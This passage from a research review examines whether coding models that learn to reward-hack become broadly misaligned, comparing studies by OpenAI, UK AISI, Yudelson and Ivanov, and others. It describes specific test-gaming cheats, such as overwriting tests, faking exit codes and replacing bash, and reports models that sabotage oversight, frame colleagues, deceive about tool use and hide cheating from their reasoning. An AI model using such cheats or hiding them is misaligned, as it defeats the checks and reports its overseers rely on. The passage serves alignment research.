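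The search for the features behind misalignment starts by running the model on the 44 questions before and after the bad training. For every feature, the researchers compute

change in feature i = average fᵢ after training − average fᵢ before training

and rank the features by how much they rose. A feature might rise without causing anything, so they tested the top 1,000 by steering, which means adding a multiple α of the feature's direction to the activations at every fragment of text:

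steered activations = activations + α × dᵢ

If a feature causes misalignment, a positive α should make the original model misbehave, and a negative α should improve the badly trained one. The researchers limited α so that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten features with the strongest effect. They then worked out what each of these features represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

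The most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. When they turned it up in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character. Turning it down in the badly trained models reduced their misalignment by varying amounts. *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI's shorter account of the same work, reports that this almost completely removed the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code but not from the one trained on bad legal information.

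This suggests why narrow training has broad effects. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of people, some of them malicious. When it is then trained to give bad answers about cars, an easy way to learn this is to strengthen a character who would give such answers, which also strengthens the character's other habits. In an experiment that directly supports this explanation, turning up the toxic persona feature in the original model, with no other change, made the model better at predicting every set of bad advice and worse at predicting almost every set of good advice.

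OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, looked at the features that had weakened. The one that fell most is strongly active at the start of the assistant's reply and appears to represent the model's usual helpful persona. Restoring it brought every misaligned model below 1% on the broad test. But suppressing protective features like this one in the original model often did little to make it misbehave. Bad training therefore seems to strengthen one persona while weakening another.

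The evidence that this explanation applies to cheating is weaker. The toxic persona feature was more active in the cheating GPT-4o than in its honest counterpart, so OpenAI sees it as a possible early warning. But it was less active than in the models trained on bad advice. A preliminary search on the cheating model found two other features. One responds to conversations in which a character deceives someone, and was the second most effective at increasing tool deception. The other responds to descriptions of crimes, and was the most effective at increasing oversight sabotage. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made sabotage and invented facts more common, but not tool deception. Tool deception may therefore depend on something more specific than a general villain persona.

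All of these measurements are of GPT-4o, which learned to cheat by imitation. There is only indirect evidence about the o3-mini copy that discovered cheating for itself, which is the model most like a coding variant. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or bad advice, and found substantial broad misalignment in many of the fields they tried, more so in a version without safety training. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes adopted an alternative persona, including a "bad boy" one. Wang and colleagues argue that the misaligned character must have been easy for training to find, since a reward is only a number and contains far less information than a written example. That inference is reasonable, but those graders explicitly gave higher rewards to harmful answers. The broad misalignment never appeared with a grader that merely failed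 to detect changed tests.

### How easily OpenAI reversed the damage

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. They used only 120 or 200 examples (the paper gives different numbers in different places), and the misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%, but did less to stop the model from writing insecure code.

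This is encouraging for developers, who can obtain a few hundred good examples. But the broad test overstates the recovery. On a larger set of questions covering more kinds of misbehavior, every measure improved, though some had still not returned to normal after 180 steps. The experiment also concerned insecure code rather than cheating. The cheating models already scored 0% on the broad test, so that test could not show whether they had recovered, and it remains unclear whether 200 honest solutions would undo their tool deception or removal of oversight.

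The team also varied the proportion of bad data. In sets of 6,000 coding examples, mild broad misalignment appeared when 75% were insecure, while for health advice 25% was enough. Few developers would overlook contamination on that scale, but these thresholds apply only to imitation. Khalifa and colleagues' experiment showed that reinforcement learning can multiply a far smaller share of cheats.

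### An open reproduction

OpenAI and Anthropic each experimented on their own models. Anthropic's study found that models that learned to cheat in the company's production coding environments became emergently misaligned. In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of UK AISI reproduced the Anthropic study with open models and tools in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose whole training process is public, and the 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model.

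The tasks were competitive programming problems in a sandbox that the researchers had made vulnerable to three cheats: the always-equal object, the early exit with a success code, and a rewrite of the test report to read "passed." Passing the tests, honestly or not, earned four times as much reward as laying out the reasoning in the required format. The researchers chose problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. This made cheating more consistent, as one would expect if the pressure to cheat is greatest when honest attempts fail.

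The models learned about the cheats in two ways. In the prompted setting, the instructions described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In the document setting, the instructions did not mention them, and the models learned about the cheats through synthetic document finetuning, which is training on about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and papers. This imitates a realistic accident, since real discussions of reward hacking can easily end up in pretraining data. The documents alone rarely led a model to cheat. A configuration mistake created a third setting that combined the two.

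All four models learned to cheat in the prompted setting under most of the training configurations the team tried. In the document setting, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

To measure misalignment, the researchers took six evaluations from the Anthropic study:

- the questions from *Emergent Misalignment*;
- questions about the model's attitude to alignment;
- questions about its goals;
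- a scenario in which it can disrupt monitoring;
- a scenario in which it can frame a colleague;
- an offer of exfiltration, meaning help in copying itself out of its developer's control.

The original scoring worked better for Claude than for small open models, which often produced confused text that the judge misclassified as scheming. Golechha and colleagues replaced it with a single judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which flags only clear evil intent, power-seeking, deception or deliberate harm. They also dropped the evaluation on goals, which penalized models for replying that they had none, and the exfiltration offer, which was in a cipher that most of the models couldn't read.

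The table gives rates of misaligned behavior on the other four. It includes every run that learned to cheat in the document setting, and the runs the team singled out in the other two settings. "Seed" distinguishes repeated runs with different random choices, and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

| Setting | Model | *Emergent Misalignment* questions | Alignment questions | Disrupting monitoring | Framing a colleague | Average |
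|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 7B, β = 0 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Prompted | Olmo 7B, β = 0.02 | 2.0% | 3.5% | 2.0% | 18.0% | 4.3% |
| Prompted | GPT-OSS 20B, β = 0 | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B, β = 0 | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
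| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 3.3% | 11.5% | 2.0% | 44.0% | 10.1% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3.0% | 71.0% | 14.8% |
| Both | GPT-OSS 20B, seed 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Both | Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 3.2% | 11.5% | 3.0% | 16.0% | 5.6% |

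The published average for the first Olmo 7B run in the document setting, 12.8%, still counts the two dropped evaluations as zeros. The four remaining rates add up to 77, which gives 12.8 when divided by six. Framing a colleague contributes 65 of the 77 points, or 84%. The other five evaluations average (2.5 + 5.5 + 4.0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 2.4%. Leaving out the two zeros raises the overall average to 19.3% and the average without the colleague scenario to 4.0%, but that scenario still accounts for most of the overall average.

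The model behaved very badly in the colleague scenario and close to normally in the others, though the overall figure of 12.8% can wrongly suggest mild misbehaviour in all of them. This is weak evidence that the model's character changed in general, but it is a serious problem for anyone who uses the model in that situation. A tester who left out the colleague scenario would have missed nearly all of the bad behaviour.

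Some of the misalignment had causes other than cheating. The researchers gave comparison models the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. Olmo 32B had a significantly higher misalignment average than its comparison model in the document setting, and both Olmo models were significantly more likely than their comparison models to frame a colleague. The difference in averages was less clear for Olmo 7B because its comparison model had also become slightly more misaligned, unlike OpenAI's honest o3-mini. For Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, the invented documents increased misalignment before any reinforcement learning. Anyone comparing the finished models only with their original releases would have attributed both effects to cheating.

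With the KL penalty at β = 0.02, some models still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning unexpectedly continued to work on the problem as if they meant to solve it. Without the penalty, the reasoning more often discussed the cheat openly. The penalty could therefore make cheating harder to catch by reading the reasoning. The team also saw more misalignment in runs without the penalty, although the two prompted Olmo 7B runs in the table, with averages of 4.0% and 4.3%, show no such difference. The researchers present the link between the penalty and misleading reasoning as tentative because they examined it closely in only a couple of comparisons.

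The measured rates may also be too low. When the researchers told a cheating Olmo 32B that it was being evaluated, its misalignment fell more than when they told it to act ethically. In the monitoring scenario, whenever the model's reasoning mentioned being tested, the judge rated its answer as aligned. The samples were small, and the researchers give them little weight.

Olmo may be less prone to this kind of spread than GPT-4o. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 32B on insecure code, as in the original emergent misalignment experiment, its average misalignment rose by only about four points, so the 5.6% to 6.4% it reached after learning to cheat is not small for this model. The result for GPT-OSS 120B is harder to explain, because the model learned to cheat in the combined setting but its average misalignment fell significantly.

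## Experiments in which cheating did not spread, and why results differ

In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov described two large models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B, that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but otherwise behaved much as before. This is the clearest published case of cheating without broader misalignment, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's result.

### Two models that learned to cheat and little else

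Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning alone, without a KL penalty. They gave the models no hints about cheats and no invented documents, so the models had to find every cheat by trial and error. Anthropic's researchers reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find cheats this way, but GPT-OSS and Kimi found their first ones fairly easily.

Nearly all the tasks were software engineering. Some came from existing collections that were already open to cheating, or that the researchers edited to make the cheating more interesting. The researchers built others so that no single cheat would work on every task. In one custom environment, each task checked the work differently, and the only thing the checks shared was that each was a command that returned an exit code of zero on success. GPT-OSS exploited this by replacing bash, the program that runs the commands, with a dummy that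 always returns zero.

GPT-OSS usually cheated by overwriting the tests or reading out the expected answers, and Kimi usually hard-coded the expected answers. In one of the cleverer cheats, on a task that called for a compression algorithm, the model stored the data uncompressed in a file, returned a short string as the "compressed" version, and had the decompressor read the file back. GPT-OSS tended to think about the problem first, write something like "let's cheat," and then reason at length about how to do it, while Kimi never said that it was cheating.

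Both models also cheated more than their untrained versions on tasks they had never seen, including ImpossibleBench, the toy conversations from *School of Reward Hacks*, and a chess test in which a model can cheat against the Stockfish engine. But they cheated much more on software tasks than on others, and in unfamiliar settings they often tried the first trick they thought of and then stopped. In a maze task where they could find the file that defined the reward, they seldom looked for it, but exploited it when they did.

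The researchers found almost no misalignment in their tests. The rate of misaligned answers to the questions from *Emergent Misalignment* stayed around 1%, and answers to questions about the models' goals didn't change either. The researchers also tested GPT-OSS with Petri, an automated auditor in which one model puts another through many invented scenarios and a judge scores the conversations. They found no significant difference from the version without the extra training. Both models scored about zero on the six evaluations from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted monitoring, which it had also done before the training.

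These results make it unlikely that either model acquired a villainous character, but they are weaker evidence against smaller faults. OpenAI's cheating copy of o3-mini also passed the broad questions and showed problems only in narrower tests, such as the one for tool deception. Petri tests for some kinds of deception, but none of the evaluations that Yudelson and Ivanov list closely resembles the tool-deception test.

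### Forbidding the cheat while rewarding it

Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to produce misalignment. Partway through training, they added an instruction never to cheat, while the grader continued to reward cheating. Some versions of the instruction called cheating a clear sign of a broken, misaligned model. A model that keeps cheating under such an instruction might learn that it is the kind of model that does what it believes to be wrong, and might then misbehave in other situations.

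Cheating dropped briefly and then rose again. After about 50 steps, the model cheated slightly more on ImpossibleBench, but the researchers detected no other change in its behavior. In the transcripts they read, the models never mentioned the instruction. The models may have learned to ignore it, in which case the experiment never created the conflict the researchers intended.

The researchers suspect that their training was too short, or that they used too few repeated runs and settings. Kimi was hard to train and never learned to cheat on SWE-Fixer, one of the existing collections. Toward the end of its run, GPT-OSS began to write random text in a small fraction of rollouts. The researchers discarded that part of the run, but whatever caused the fault may have affected earlier parts too. They consider their result almost no evidence about whether this kind of training could make future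 models dangerous.

### Comparable experiments

This experiment and Anthropic's differ in too many ways for us to tell from those two alone why their results disagree. Three other experiments help explain it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the smaller GPT-OSS 20B on a subset of the same tasks. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, taught Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to cheat on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained seven open models, mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, on competitive programming problems with a weak grader.

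| Study | Model | Hints or documents about the cheats | Cheats that worked | Misalignment beyond cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | Hints or documents | Three | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Hints, documents or both | Three | Uneven, mostly in two scenarios |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints, with or without documents | A few | Clear rise |
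| Beigi and colleagues | Mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | None | Three | Rises during training |
| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini | None | Changes to the tests | None on broad questions, some on narrower tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | None | Many and varied | Near zero |
| Khursheed and colleagues | GPT-OSS 20B | None reported | A subset of the same tasks | Near zero, with a slight rise in one test |

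The last column uses more than one scale. Jose and Stastny average ten measures, eight of them from Petri, including mild ones such as whether the model did something disappointing. They also kept only the Petri measures that distinguished between their models, which makes a difference easier to find.

The published studies may not be representative either. According to one commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post, several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way failed and were never published. Outsiders can't check this, but it is a good reason not to use the table to estimate how often cheating spreads.

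### The choice of model

To test whether GPT-OSS and Kimi resist this kind of change, Yudelson and Ivanov gave both models supervised training on insecure code, as in the original emergent misalignment experiment. Both became broadly misaligned, so they can change in this way, at least when they learn by imitation. But a model with a settled personality might lose it when copying someone else's cheats and not when practicing its own.

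GPT-OSS models seem to learn to cheat readily, usually without becoming broadly misaligned. In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS 20B's cheating rate on impossible LiveCodeBench problems rose from 3% to 38%, while egregious misalignment stayed near zero and harmful actions became only slightly more common in a test of agentic behavior. However, the same model sometimes disrupted monitoring in Golechha and colleagues' runs. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on examples of exploits still cheated in about 25% of cases without being asked to, compared with under 5% for Qwen models. How easily a model learns to cheat therefore seems separate from how easily cheating changes the rest of its behavior.

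Golechha and colleagues suggested that open models have a weak sense of identity, and that a model might need a firm one to go from "I am doing bad things" to "I am a bad model." They therefore predicted that training a model to have a consistent character first would produce more misalignment. Khursheed and colleagues ran almost exactly this experiment, teaching GPT-OSS 20B a set of rules, including a rule never to game an evaluation, and then rewarding it for cheating. The model learned to cheat anyway, but egregious misalignment still stayed near zero. This counts against the prediction, although the character training was modest and the model was small.

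Another suggestion, from the discussion under Yudelson and Ivanov's post, is that the effect is stronger in models without prior training in long reasoning. The table fits this reasonably well, since Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-Coder lack such training, while GPT-OSS, Kimi K2.5 and o3-mini are reasoning models. However, o3-mini became broadly misaligned when OpenAI's grader rewarded insecure code, so training in reasoning doesn't protect a model from every harmful reward. The choice of model probably explains part of the difference between studies, but no one has yet trained two model families on the same varied tasks at a similar scale.

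### Documents that describe cheating

Yudelson and Ivanov think the missing documents plausibly made a difference. Articles about reward hacking may teach a model to see many different tricks as one trait and to associate that trait with malice. Learning to cheat would then make the model malicious too. A model that has to discover each trick for itself might treat it as just another way to pass a test.

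Jose and Stastny provide good evidence that what a model has read about cheaters can affect what else changes when it learns to cheat. They trained Llama on about 19,000 invented documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. When this model later learned to cheat, it justified its moral choices by their consequences much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

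Their main experiment shows how hard this influence is to control. They wrote about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable and useful to developers, hoping to prevent the spread. The model adopted this opinion and defended it in debate, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the overall measure, and the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, only this one produces a gap this large, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, despite their friendly tone, strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character.

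However, the documents are not necessary. The models in the five runs without them still became more misaligned as they learned to cheat, as did some of Golechha and colleagues' models that had only hints in the prompt. Yudelson and Ivanov reply that hints may have a similar effect, because they also present the tricks as a recognizable kind of misconduct.

Beigi and colleagues' experiment is harder to explain this way, because their models saw only the problem statement. At each saved stage of training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of cheating solutions. They asked whether each one solved the task, whether the grader would accept it, and how it got past the grader. Two other models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and the researchers computed

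Φ = share of cheating solutions for which all three answers score at least 4

Across the saved checkpoints, Φ accounted for 77% of the variation in how often the model gave misaligned answers to the questions from *Emergent Misalignment*. It also began to rise about 45 steps before misalignment did. But many things rise together during training, and Beigi and colleagues present the link only as a correlation. A correlation can also be strong when the misalignment is slight. If the effect is substantial, this is the best evidence that cheating can spread without documents or hints.

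### A few memorable cheats or many varied ones

Researchers disagree about whether training on more varied cheats should cause more or less misalignment. Golechha and colleagues expected more. They argued that a model can memorize three tricks, but when there are many, the simplest thing to learn is a general tendency to seek reward, which is more likely to affect the model's character. Yudelson and Ivanov had a similar intuition, so they tried to build tasks that a model couldn't beat by memorizing.

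Yudelson and Ivanov's result suggests the opposite. They now consider it possible that a model that uses the same cheat every time comes to see itself as a cheater, while a model that uses many different cheats learns each as a response to a particular situation. Consistent with this, every study in the table with a clear rise in misalignment used a small number of fixed cheats. But Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing their results, and they doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's production environments.

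Khursheed and colleagues' result can't show whether the tasks or the model explains the difference, because they used both the same tasks and the same model family. Training Llama 3.3 on the varied tasks, or GPT-OSS 120B on Jose and Stastny's 103 problems, would be a better test. Other researchers can request the varied tasks from Yudelson and Ivanov, who have not made the code public because they fear that AI companies might train on it without checking what it contains.

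The subject matter of the tasks is a less likely explanation. Almost all of Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks were software engineering, but the studies that found misalignment also trained their models on code.

### The KL penalty and reasoning that omits the cheat

In a June 2026 follow-up, UK AISI repeated its earlier comparison of training with and without a KL penalty. In all three repeat runs of Olmo 32B, the penalty made the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B left the cheat out of its reasoning about 70% of the time even without the penalty, and nearly always with it.

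The researchers propose that the model's reasoning can fail to match its behavior because the penalty applies to the reasoning as well as the final code. The starting model would rarely write "I will fake the test result," so writing this incurs a large penalty, while a familiar attempt to solve the problem incurs a small one. If the model can cheat without first reasoning about it, it can leave those words out without losing reward. In support of this, applying the penalty only to the final output roughly halved the mismatch between reasoning and behavior.

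UK AISI also found about three times as much misalignment in models whose reasoning described their cheating as in models whose reasoning did not. This held both for a model trained without the penalty and for one trained with the penalty and a reward for honest reasoning, so describing the cheating seems to matter more than the penalty. Perhaps a model learns something about itself from repeatedly writing that it is cheating, which it would not learn from cheating without saying so.

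This may well explain differences among the Olmo runs, but it makes Yudelson and Ivanov's result more puzzling. They used no penalty, and GPT-OSS openly wrote that it was going to cheat, so this explanation implies that it should have been among the most misaligned models in the table. Only Kimi's silence about cheating fits the explanation.

### Length and scale of training

If Yudelson and Ivanov's training was too weak, a longer run might have produced the misalignment they did not find. Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that a long run is not always necessary. Their training lasted 24 steps of four problems each, and by the end the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Misalignment rose along with cheating, and in the models that had read the approving documents, it then stayed flat until the end of training.

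That plateau is expected, because the group-relative method stops changing a model once all its rollouts cheat. Most of the learning therefore happens while the model is shifting from honest work to cheating, and later steps add little.

This also suggests a weakness in the attempt to provoke misalignment with a prompt that forbids cheating. Yudelson and Ivanov added the prompt to models that already cheated, when much of the relevant learning may have already happened. Golechha and colleagues' hinted models, which were told from the start not to cheat, did show some misalignment.

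In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined part of the commercial-scale reinforcement learning that produced o3 and found no misaligned behavior on two of the evaluations from Anthropic's study. But successful cheating remained very rare throughout that part of training, so the result provides little evidence about what happens when a model trained at that scale is rewarded for cheating.

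### A toolkit of tricks or a changed character

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Its behavior in training would have looked correct whichever of the two it had learned. Similarly, coding models that cheat in the same way during training can have learned very different lessons.

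Yudelson and Ivanov favor the idea that their models learned a toolkit, meaning a collection of tricks and a mild inclination to use them. If a commercial coding variant has learned such a toolkit, it should cheat mainly on tasks that resemble its training, and unevenly elsewhere. Its conversation, advice and treatment of colleagues should stay much as they were in the base release. Outside coding, the developer could then rely on most of the alignment evidence from the base release, and concentrate new testing on cheating.

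The rival view is that the model infers from its own cheating that it is a bad assistant, and its character changes to match. A coding variant might then misbehave even when no grader would reward it, for example by framing a colleague or giving malicious advice. Alignment tests on the base release would no longer reliably predict the variant's behavior in any setting, and a model that passed every coding test could still be dangerous elsewhere.

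Some findings fit neither picture well. Beigi and colleagues copied Qwen2.5-Coder-14B when it was cheating on about 40% of tasks, then trained the copies further with different graders. When they blocked two of the three cheats, the model switched to the third within 60 steps. With an honest grader, cheating fell to 3%, but Φ barely changed. When they restored the weak grader, the model was cheating regularly again after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The model adapted more flexibly than a collection of memorized tricks would allow, but it also worked honestly when only honest work was rewarded.

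Such a model may have learned to look for whatever will satisfy its judge. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to game code tests also raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. OpenAI saw o3 reason more about rewards and graders as training went on, and search its environment for a grader. A coding variant with this tendency would seem polite and harmless in conversation, but might report success it hadn't achieved when it expected nobody to check.

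Yudelson and Ivanov reasonably object that a model with a general drive for reward should exploit any task with an obvious score, but theirs often didn't look for a way to do so. They concede that limited ability may partly explain this. If so, a more capable model given the same training might search harder and behave more as if it had a general drive for reward.

### Why the open studies don't settle the matter for a commercial model

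Outsiders lack the facts needed to apply either Yudelson and Ivanov's result or Golechha and colleagues' to a commercial coding variant. OpenAI has not published the tasks it used to train the Codex models, how many had exploitable graders, or how long the training lasted. UK AISI could not establish whether the leading companies use a KL penalty.

Two known differences should make cheating less likely to spread in a commercial model. The developer is trying to prevent cheating, so its model should be rewarded for it far less often than the models in these experiments were, and the base release has usually had more safety training than Olmo. Two other differences should make spread more likely. A more capable model can find loopholes that its developer missed, and commercial tasks are more realistic. Yudelson and Ivanov say their own tasks were almost certainly less realistic than those in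 Anthropic's study, which found the strongest and most consistent spread.

A developer is much better placed to find out, because it can search the training rollouts for rewarded cheats and run the same misalignment tests on copies of the model saved before and after the cheating began.

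## What coding training without rewarded cheating does to other behaviour

Coding training may still change a model's other behaviour after a developer closes every loophole in its graders. Two comparison models from the experiments on cheating had different results. OpenAI's o3-mini with the strict grader became somewhat more honest as it trained, while UK AISI's Olmo 7B with the cheats disabled became slightly more misaligned.

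### Bug fixing with protected tests

The most direct evidence comes from a control in Khursheed and colleagues' study of GPT-OSS 20B. Before any coding training, they taught the model a constitution, a document that sets out how it should behave. Its five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The last two were included to measure how much of this teaching later training removes, since the original model had neither preference.

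The "assigned-rules" version of the constitution told the model to follow the rules because the constitution says so, while the "value-grounded" version derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Each model then had 50 steps of one of two kinds of coding training. One used a subset of Yudelson and Ivanov's cheatable tasks. The other, which the researchers call standard coding RL, used bug-fixing tasks from a collection called SWE-smith and restored the tests and their configuration before grading.

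After standard training, the assigned-rules model cheated on 0.5% of the impossible LiveCodeBench problems (1 of 204 usable problems), the same as before, and the value-grounded model's rate rose to 6.4% (13 of 204). After training that rewarded cheating, the rates were 52% and 13%, respectively. On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, which look more like the bug fixing the models had practiced, standard training lowered cheating in both models. But on the toy conversations from *School of Reward Hacks*, the assigned-rules model's rate rose from 23% to 30%. Standard training seems to have reduced cheating most on tasks similar to those the models practiced.

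The results outside coding are also mixed. MASK is a benchmark that pressures a model to say things it believes are false. Standard training on honest bug fixing raised the lying rate from 18.6% to 25.2% in the assigned-rules model and from 18.2% to 22.7% in the value-grounded model. After training that rewarded cheating, the rates were 29.4% and 20.0%, so the value-grounded model lied more after standard training.

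Neither model showed signs of behaving worse more broadly. In scenarios where the model could leak a company's secrets, blackmail someone or let a person die, the rate of harmful actions fell from 9.6% to 7.0% in one model and from 3.7% to 3.0% in the other. Clearly misaligned answers to the *Emergent Misalignment* questions stayed at or below 0.5%.

It is unclear why lying rose, but something similar had happened earlier, during character training. The first two stages, on invented documents and example answers, reduced lying on MASK. The third stage used reinforcement learning with a judge that enforced the constitution, including its honesty rule, but lying returned almost to its original rate. Perhaps many kinds of reinforcement learning make a model more likely to do what its prompt asks, and MASK's prompts push it toward a false statement. Khursheed and colleagues did not test this.

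Standard coding training also changed the markers. Both models had almost always preferred an American company to a foreign one, but afterwards they did so only 59.5% and 77.0% of the time, although fixing bugs has nothing to do with nationality. Another control in the study gave the models reinforcement learning on harmless requests, some of them rewritten as math problems. The rate at which the character-trained models gave harmful answers to dangerous requests disguised as math then rose from at most 1.4% to roughly the original model's 8%. Unrelated training can apparently undo a recently added trait, which is a good reason to recheck any late safety training after the coding stage.

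This is one small control, however. The researchers ran standard training once per model, so some of the rise in lying may be chance variation between runs. They tested it only on models already taught to love Monterey Jack, not on the original GPT-OSS 20B, whereas commercial variants start from releases without that earlier training. They also trained a small adapter for 50 steps, far less than in a commercial run.

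### Conversation in the training mix

Continuing to train a model on conversation alongside the code might protect its character, and Khursheed and colleagues tried this in their rewarded-cheating runs. They added 125 one-turn requests to every training step. The model answered each request eight times, and these answers made up about a quarter of the text it produced. In some runs the requests were questions about the constitution's rules, and the constitution judge graded the answers. In others they were ordinary chat requests, and the answers were graded for helpfulness.

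Models trained with constitution questions mixed in cheated on ImpossibleBench at least as much as those trained with chat mixed in. On *School of Reward Hacks*, which consists of one-turn requests, they cheated 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% for both models trained with chat. They had learned to respect the rule in conversation but not in the coding environment, so a developer that tested them only in conversation would have thought the mixture worked. Nobody tried either mixture with standard coding training, so it is unknown whether either would have prevented the rise in lying.

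On the impossible SWE-bench tasks, three monitoring models caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. This gap largely disappeared on the 70 tasks where every model cheated, so most of it came from differences in which tasks the models cheated on.

In the other half of the study, the researchers rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as math. The character-trained models learned this more slowly but ended up answering about as often as the original model. Before 92% of their harmful answers, they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon." The original model did this 34% of the time. So a model can remember a rule well and still break it, and testing whether it can recite its rules after coding training would show little about whether it follows them.

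### An argument that refusals should survive

There is a theoretical case for expecting little damage. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. For a given prompt, suppose the model can respond in several ways. Way r has starting probability p₀(r), succeeds with probability g(r) and is safe with probability s(r). The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β is then

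p(r) = p₀(r) × w(r) / average of w, where w(r) = e^(g(r)/β)

Training makes each way of responding more likely according to how well it succeeds. The average change in safety follows directly:

change in safety = covariance of s and w / average of w

If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

That condition fails when a grader accepts cheats, because misbehavior is then correlated with success, and the usual KL penalty is too weak to prevent the shift. The argument also has a gap that matters more for honest training. The formula treats each prompt separately, but real training changes weights that all prompts share, so training on one kind of prompt can affect behavior on another.

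Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with CodeR1, a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to write code. On 1,000 harmful prompts, the original gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time and CodeR1 14.9%, a difference well within chance. The differences on four smaller sets of prompts were also too small to distinguish from chance, and a second scoring model rated CodeR1 slightly safer on all five sets.

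The paper's general conclusion that this kind of training preserves safety is less well supported, because it relies on an average over several models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics went from 9.9% to 15.7% on the same 1,000 prompts, an increase of nearly four standard errors. Large improvements in a math model that started out very unsafe partly offset this in the average. The tests also used only single questions, with no tools.

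Training by imitation seems to do more damage. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained five models on harmless examples of agents solving tasks with code. All five then refused fewer harmful coding tasks. Refusal rates fell from 15.2% to 2.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 19.9% to 3.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 40.1% to 37.0% for GPT-4o mini. All five also completed more of the harmful tasks, partly because they had become more skilled.

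The damage extends beyond refusals. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on harmless examples of tool use raised the rate at which it leaked confidential information in a test scenario from 4.6% to 15.5%. Coding variants are often trained by imitation before reinforcement learning, so the whole process may affect refusals even if reinforcement learning doesn't.

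### Reinforcement learning for web search

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) examined models' refusals after training them to use web search. No published study has done this in comparable detail for coding tools. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and a small Llama 3.2 to answer factual questions with a search engine. The reward depended on a correct final answer and correct formatting, and the training data contained nothing harmful.

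They then gave the models harmful requests and had a judge score, from 0 to 100, how firmly the model refused, how safe the whole response was, and how safe each search query was. In ordinary use, the trained models refused as firmly as the originals. The trained Qwen scored 92.5 for refusal against the original's 91.8, and the trained Llama scored 97.1 against 96.2. When asked how to launder money, for instance, the trained Qwen declined and searched for the legal consequences.

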